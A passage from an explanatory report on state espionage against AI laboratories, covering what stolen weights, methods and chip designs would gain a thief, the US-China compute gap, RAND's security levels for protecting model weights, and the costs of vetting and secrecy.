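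Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, was not fully convinced by Gilli and Gilli's argument. He points out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that governments need export controls precisely because technical difficulty doesn't stop technology from spreading. On this view, some of the difficulty attributed to tacit knowledge comes from laws that keep China from buying parts and tools. He adds that countries learn from the weapons they buy. Gilli and Gilli answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) with the example of jet engines, where even a 0.1% chance of failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

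*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given in 2014 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed China's better weapons to both foreign technology, some of it stolen, and China's own improved manufacturing. This suggests how both sides could be right, and it fits the East German finding that stolen information helped most where the thief was already competent. China's manufacturing and AI industries are both much stronger than in 2014, so the tacit-knowledge argument is probably weaker for China now than when Gilli and Gilli made it.

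### Weights, methods and designs

The argument hardly applies to model weights, because they already contain the results of the developers' skill and a thief can use them without understanding how the developers made them. The thief needs software to run the model and enough chips to hold it, which a state can easily obtain. A three-terabyte model would fit on about 40 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so a data centre with tens of thousands of chips could run many hundreds of copies. The thief could also distil the model more efficiently than an outside customer can, because it would have the full probabilities behind each answer.

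Stolen model weights go out of date quickly, and they don't show the thief how to build a successor, except to the extent that the model can do that research itself. If a model could do most of the work of AI researchers, the thief could use it to develop successors, and the gain from stealing it could last much longer.

Training methods are often simple enough to remember. An engineer who learns that an approach halves the computing needed for training can explain it to a new employer in a few sentences. The East German result about a few very valuable reports is especially relevant here, because one correct idea may be worth more than thousands of pages of documentation. Tacit knowledge matters more for training methods than for weights, since someone has to make the method work on different hardware and recognise when a training run is going wrong. The leading Chinese companies employ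 people who can do that, and a thief without such a team would gain much less.

Designs for chips and data centres are the most similar to designs for fighter jets. A complete set of chip drawings would not give China the machines to make the most advanced chips or the experience to run those machines with few defects. Epoch AI's researchers describe Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, as stuck with older manufacturing processes, so its suppliers could not simply produce a stolen American design. Data-centre software is easier to copy, but a thief still needs engineers to adapt it and a large cluster of chips for it to manage. Linwei Ding, for example, never turned Google's documents into a product.

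### The chips a thief still lacks

Stolen files don't give a country more chips. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that the campus has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

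| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity now, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| Expected on 22 December 2026 | 104,000 | No figure |
| Expected in early 2028 | 141,000 | No figure |

Figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2* put Horinger at 5.5% of Colossus 2 now and about 7% when its next building opens. But according to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued until early 2028, Horinger's 141,000 would be only about 2% of the record.

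One site is an imperfect measure of a country, because Chinese companies also have other data centres, use American chips that they bought or smuggled, and rent computing abroad. But the gap between the countries is still very large. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is currently a bigger obstacle than chip design. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

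A better training method makes up for some of this shortage. But the computing needed would have to halve more than four times to cancel out a 25-fold disadvantage, and the American companies would already be using the same methods.

Russia and Iran would face the same limit more severely. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, note that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. They think many states could run advanced models on their own hardware but could not train them at the leaders' pace. Stolen weights could therefore give such a state a much better model than it could build itself, but no way to replace it.

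### A nine-month lead

An example with invented numbers shows how these limits interact. Suppose that:

- an American company is nine months ahead of a Chinese one, and both improve at the same steady pace;
- the Chinese company steals the weights of the leader's best model on the day the leader finishes it;
- it needs two months to get the model running and into use;
- its own research continues as before.

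The theft gives the Chinese company the model in two months, whereas matching it without the theft would take nine, so the company gains seven months. What happens next depends on whether it can train a successor.

| Months after the theft | Gap without the theft | Gap if the thief can only run the weights | Gap if it can also train successors at the leader's pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
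| 2 | 9 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 9 | 9 months | 9 months | 2 months |
| 12 | 9 months | 9 months | 2 months |

In the third column, the gain is largest in month two and disappears by month nine, when the company's own research reaches the level of the stolen model. The last column holds only if the company has enough chips and the right methods, which the weights alone don't provide. It probably overstates the gain for a company with far less computing power than the leader. The narrower gap may also matter while it lasts, since a leader that discovers a rival close behind may take fewer precautions.

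The gain from stealing a model's weights is the developer's lead over the thief, minus the age of the weights when the thief gets them, minus the time the thief needs to put them to use. A Chinese company that would gain seven months from new weights would gain four if the weights were three months old. Epoch AI has measured Chinese lags of four to fourteen months, so with new weights and a two-month delay in using them, the gain would be two to twelve months. The delay could be longer on Chinese chips, whose software Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as bug-prone and poorly documented.

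The thief could even end up worse off. If it relied on the stolen model and let its own research slow by a fifth, it would be almost eleven months behind instead of nine by the time its own work reached the stolen model's level. A similar but larger slowdown may have happened in East Germany.

### The annual loss figures

Politicians more often quote estimates of what the victims lose than of what the thief gains. In the best-known estimate, a private American commission on intellectual property theft said in 2017 that the annual cost to the US economy was between $225 billion and $600 billion. At the low end of such estimates, Glitz and Meyersson's draft cites an FBI figure of $19 billion from 2013.

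The commission added together counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets. Trade secrets made up at least four-fifths of the total, at $180 billion to $540 billion, but nobody had counted those thefts. The commission took an earlier estimate by consultants that such theft costs 1% to 3% of GDP, and applied it to an economy of about $18 trillion. The consultants had looked at the size of other illicit activities, such as tax evasion, corruption and drug trafficking, and assumed that trade-secret theft was on a similar scale. Their estimate also included theft by domestic competitors and criminals, so even a correct total would not measure what foreign states take.

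The draft also cites a German estimate of €11.8 billion a year, from a security consultancy that surveyed almost 7,000 companies. Such surveys have a different weakness, because losses are very uneven and a few answers can determine the total. In 2011, Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft showed how large the resulting errors can be in surveys of cybercrime. If one person in a sample of 1,000 wrongly claims to have lost $50,000, the estimate for a population of 200 million rises by $10 billion.

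Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, followed American firms after 164 known cases of attempted economic espionage, about four-fifths of them linked to China. Where the theft succeeded, the victim's revenue was about 40% lower within five years than that of comparable firms in its industry. They found no such fall after failed attempts, which is good evidence that the theft itself did the damage, though a company with poor security may also be badly run in other ways. The study covers only cases that were detected and made public, so multiplying its result by a guess at the number of secret thefts would not produce a reliable national total.

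Even a well-measured loss to the victim is a poor guide to the thief's gain. American exports in the affected industries fell by about 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that Chinese exports rose in response. They caution that a Chinese company might use stolen technology to replace imports at home, which export figures would miss. East Germany, by contrast, gained a good deal without measurably harming West German productivity, probably because the two countries' companies hardly competed.

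None of these totals gives a separate figure for AI. Kao and Tadepalli found that the fall in revenue was concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. They suggest that technology in fast-moving industries becomes obsolete before a thief can do much damage with it, but accept that other explanations are possible. If their explanation is right, AI companies, which spend heavily on research, should recover from a theft more easily than makers of paint or sprinklers.

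## Security assessments of AI laboratories and the measures taken

No laboratory can keep out every thief, so its security has to be judged by which thieves it could stop. AI companies and governments mostly discuss this using a five-level scale that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out what it would take to keep attackers from stealing a frontier model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and listed 38 methods of attack, most of them already used in the real world. For each method, the experts scored how likely a single operation by each of five numbered classes of attacker would be to succeed, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a class scored above 1 for a method, the researchers included defences against that method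 in the security level with the same number as the class.

The classes are defined by an operation's resources, as reprinted in a 2026 sequel to the report.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | People | Time | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
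| 4 | Leading state services, in a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders usually have little money, but their access makes up for it, so they are in the third class. An insider who works for a foreign state belongs in a higher class.

RAND makes less confident claims for the higher security levels. Level 1 should "likely" stop amateurs, while level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. The scores also apply to a single attempt, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a laboratory had a 90% chance of stopping each operation, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only about a 35% chance of stopping ten in a row.

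The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. Many of the national security specialists said that most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND's top levels therefore rest largely on the judgement of people who can't show their evidence. This is a reason to treat the levels as a rough common language rather than a measurement, as RAND also presents them.

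The scale originally covered only weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended it to training methods and other technical ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, after consulting 20 experts. A company can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers, but hundreds of its employees may know a valuable idea. The experts worried most about human spying and careless talk. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee only the knowledge their own work requires.

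### Where the laboratories stand

The companies say little about how secure they are, partly because details would help attackers. Their best-known public commitments date from 2025. That May, Anthropic introduced a stricter standard for protecting the weights of its most capable models. It was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. This is roughly RAND's level 3 without its hardest requirement. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's levels directly and recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but that recommendation doesn't show outsiders how well Google protects its current models.

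In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that a few might have begun on level 4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no company had stated its level publicly.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) estimates that private investment could get AI laboratories to level 3 in about a year and to level 4 in two or three, but that level 5 would take at least five years and need active government support. A laboratory that began in July 2026 would therefore reach level 5 in mid-2031 at the earliest. Wasil and colleagues argued in 2024 that the government should make sure protections are in place before developers build sufficiently capable models. On the newer timetable, that would mean either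 starting work on the protections very early or delaying the models.

The RAND reports and the July paper are less independent than they look. Several people worked on more than one of them, and three of the July paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations, and independent reviewers checked it with that in mind. The estimates still warrant caution because the paper does not derive them step by step.

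Known incidents fit the outsiders' view. Google missed a year of Linwei Ding's uploads, and by its own estimate, OpenAI took about two days to find the recorder in its executives' conference room. Both cases involve an accused or convicted employee, the kind of threat level 3 is supposed to handle. But neither shows how the companies would cope with a state hacking operation, and Google has had nearly three years to improve since it caught Ding.

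### What Congress heard

On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not doing enough to protect AI companies from spying. The hearing's broader subject was the threats facing the country 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, including drones, biotechnology and foreign influence campaigns, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

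Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies," according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that AI would change how agencies detect human spies, and called for stricter enforcement of chip controls.

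In its coverage of the hearing, Defense One reported no new cases of theft. The witnesses were experienced but no longer in government, so their testimony is better evidence of how agencies had set their priorities than of what China was doing inside laboratories that summer.

At a later hearing of the same committee, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, focused on what should change. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, he proposes a "security compact" in which the government would share secret warnings and help vet staff, while the laboratories would meet serious standards for access and monitoring. He also wants officials to notice when a start-up's technology becomes important enough to attract spies, and to offer help before a break-in occurs. Feith asked what government and industry had learned from the Ding case.

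### Vetting the staff

Most technology companies use commercial background checks, which typically cover criminal records and previous jobs. According to Gekker and colleagues, these checks can't show whether a person has debts that make them vulnerable to blackmail, worrying contacts with foreign intelligence, or relatives a state could threaten. Government investigators can look into finances, foreign travel, drug use and mental health treatment, and may require a polygraph test. Lying to them can be a crime.

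The paper proposes adapting these investigations for people who handle weights or secret methods. The experts behind it ranked the idea tenth for cost-effectiveness but outside their top ten for importance. The paper's two main examples of insider threats are Ding and the North Koreans who get remote jobs with stolen identities. Neither is a very strong argument for a deep investigation before hiring. Better identity checks would catch many of the North Koreans. Ding's known dealings with Chinese companies began about three years after Google hired him, so an earlier investigation might have found nothing.

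Chenguang Gong, the missile-detection engineer, is a better example because he applied to Chinese talent programmes for years before he joined the company he stole from, and a thorough investigator might have discovered this. The paper's proposal to repeat checks when a person's access or circumstances change would be more useful in a case like Ding's.

Government vetting also fails. Edward Snowden had a security clearance. Ji Chaoqun, whom the MSS recruited while he was a student, joined the US Army Reserve after denying on a form that he had been in contact with a foreign government. The form did not keep him out, but prosecutors later used his false answer against him, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of lying to the army and acting as a Chinese agent.

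Gekker and colleagues suggest that DCSA, the agency that oversees cleared defence contractors, could help AI companies set up facilities for classified work. But DCSA is already far behind on its inspections, so it would probably need many more staff.

### What governments have done

The White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced American AI from foreign threats, and in June 2026 it issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. But Defense One noted in July that AI had no dedicated counterintelligence framework. By contrast, recent executive orders had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum computing research.

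The US Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to keep advanced technology from hostile states. It had brought 25 cases by the end of 2024, including the prosecutions of Ding and of Weibao Wang, the former Apple engineer who flew to China. Not all of the cases involved stolen research, and three of the first five concerned goods or materials for Russia or Iran.

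The Trump administration has reportedly disbanded the Strike Force. On 5 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a new task force, which may take over some of its work. It is too early to judge the task force by its cases, since even Ding's first indictment came two months after the FBI searched his home.

Governments have made more detailed rules for universities.

| Place | Main measures | Effect |
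| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A 2021 presidential memorandum (NSPM-33) and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 | Applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign posts and funding; the act bars members of "malign" talent programmes from federally funded projects |
| United Kingdom | The Academic Technology Approval Scheme, extended from students to researchers in 2021, and the National Security and Investment Act 2021 | Many foreigners need approval to study or research sensitive subjects; ministers can block transfers of technology |
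| European Union | A Council recommendation of May 2024 | Advises governments, funders and universities to assess risks; it is not binding and targets no country |
| Canada | A 2024 policy on sensitive research | Denies federal grants for sensitive work, including some AI research, to people affiliated with listed foreign institutions |

The British and Canadian measures have had visible effects. In July 2022 British ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing machine-vision technology to a Beijing company. Canada's first list named 103 institutions, 85 of them in China, 12 in Iran and six in Russia.

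The rules also leave large gaps. The British approval scheme checks people who come to Britain, so it would not help a professor find out who was funding a Chinese partner's work, as in the projects that MI5 linked to the MSS. More importantly, most of these rules apply to universities and grant recipients, but companies now do most frontier AI research.

China protects its AI research by restricting travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they might reveal secrets or be detained by Washington as bargaining chips. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand over their passports. RAND's researchers also include strict travel policies, but only at security level 4 and above. The reports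 suggest that Beijing considers at least some Chinese AI research worth stealing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies only copy.

### Slower research

RAND expects the first two levels to cost companies little. At level 3, staff start to notice the restrictions. To protect training methods at level 4, a company would review employees' publications, require them to report certain relationships and let them work remotely only from approved places. At level 5, it would ban remote work on these methods and might house researchers on site. It would also stop anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments, although AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

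The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary to defend against states and very expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the price. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of the most elaborate physical protections, while former intelligence staff mostly considered them essential.

The researchers did not estimate how much work would slow down, but even a modest slowdown could matter. If a company nine months ahead slowed by a tenth while its rival kept a steady pace, it would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year. The lead would be gone in seven and a half years without any theft.

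Supporters of strong security answer that a single theft could cost the company more than the security would, and that the company doesn't have to protect everything equally. It could, for example, aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. They also recommend starting early on the slowest parts, such as secure buildings, so that the company can tighten its rules quickly if it has to. The case is convincing for levels 1 to 3, but above that it depends on how likely a theft is, and nobody outside the intelligence services has good evidence on that.

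### Discrimination

Strict vetting could exclude many of the people who do the research. According to MacroPolo, a former American think tank, 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. American security clearances normally go only to citizens. Even a fair investigator checking foreign contacts will also have more questions about someone with parents in Shanghai than about someone with parents in Ohio.

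Companies can break anti-discrimination law by being too cautious about security. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using export-control checks in a way that discriminated against non-citizens. Some witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese economic espionage warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

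Feith proposes judging people by their access, conduct and undisclosed affiliations while protecting civil liberties. Gekker and colleagues suggest a tailored check that would not require a full clearance. Canada also assesses people by affiliation rather than nationality. In contrast, Britain's approval scheme exempts citizens of the United States, the EU and several other countries, so two people with the same job offer can face different rules because of their nationality.

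Judging staff by their conduct is fairer than judging them by nationality, and probably more effective, since Ding's secret companies were a much better warning sign than his nationality. It won't remove bias entirely, because managers still decide whose conduct looks suspicious. A company could test for bias by comparing how often it investigates staff of different backgrounds and how often those investigations find anything.

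### Less openness

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was restricting some projects so that staff could discuss them only with colleagues who also had access. Such restrictions keep information from other staff as well as from spies, and a researcher who can't see a whole project may be unable to notice that it is unsafe. Outside scientists also learn less from a company that reviews every publication for secrets.

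RAND's researchers respond that companies should choose which ideas deserve protection, and they include protected channels for whistleblowers from level 2. The EU similarly says research should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Under both approaches, someone must decide what needs protection, and a company will be tempted to call an idea a security risk when it mainly wants to keep it from competitors. Whistleblower channels help only if the people using them know enough to recognize the problem.

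### Closer ties with the security services

A laboratory that wants level 5 protection needs the government's help, because companies can't run their own foreign intelligence services and only the government can give them secret warnings. Gekker and colleagues describe partnerships that could include government-backed secure sites, public money and testing by government hackers. Wasil and colleagues would go further and place government auditors inside companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

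This help would give the government power over the laboratories. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials may treat a company that refuses their terms, and they could pressure a company more easily if its researchers needed clearances. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. RAND also warned in 2024 that a laboratory will find it much harder to protect its model weights if its own country's intelligence services target domestic companies.

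Supporters reply that the laboratories are already defending themselves against foreign states and would be worse off doing so alone. Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said closer work between intelligence and law enforcement must come with rigorous oversight, and that America does not need to copy the surveillance of authoritarian states. Feith would keep help for start-ups voluntary and impose stricter duties only on those that receive secrets or sensitive contracts. Gekker and colleagues propose independent audits, perhaps under a joint government-industry board. Such a board could expose an abuse of power, but it couldn't stop a president from withdrawing a clearance.
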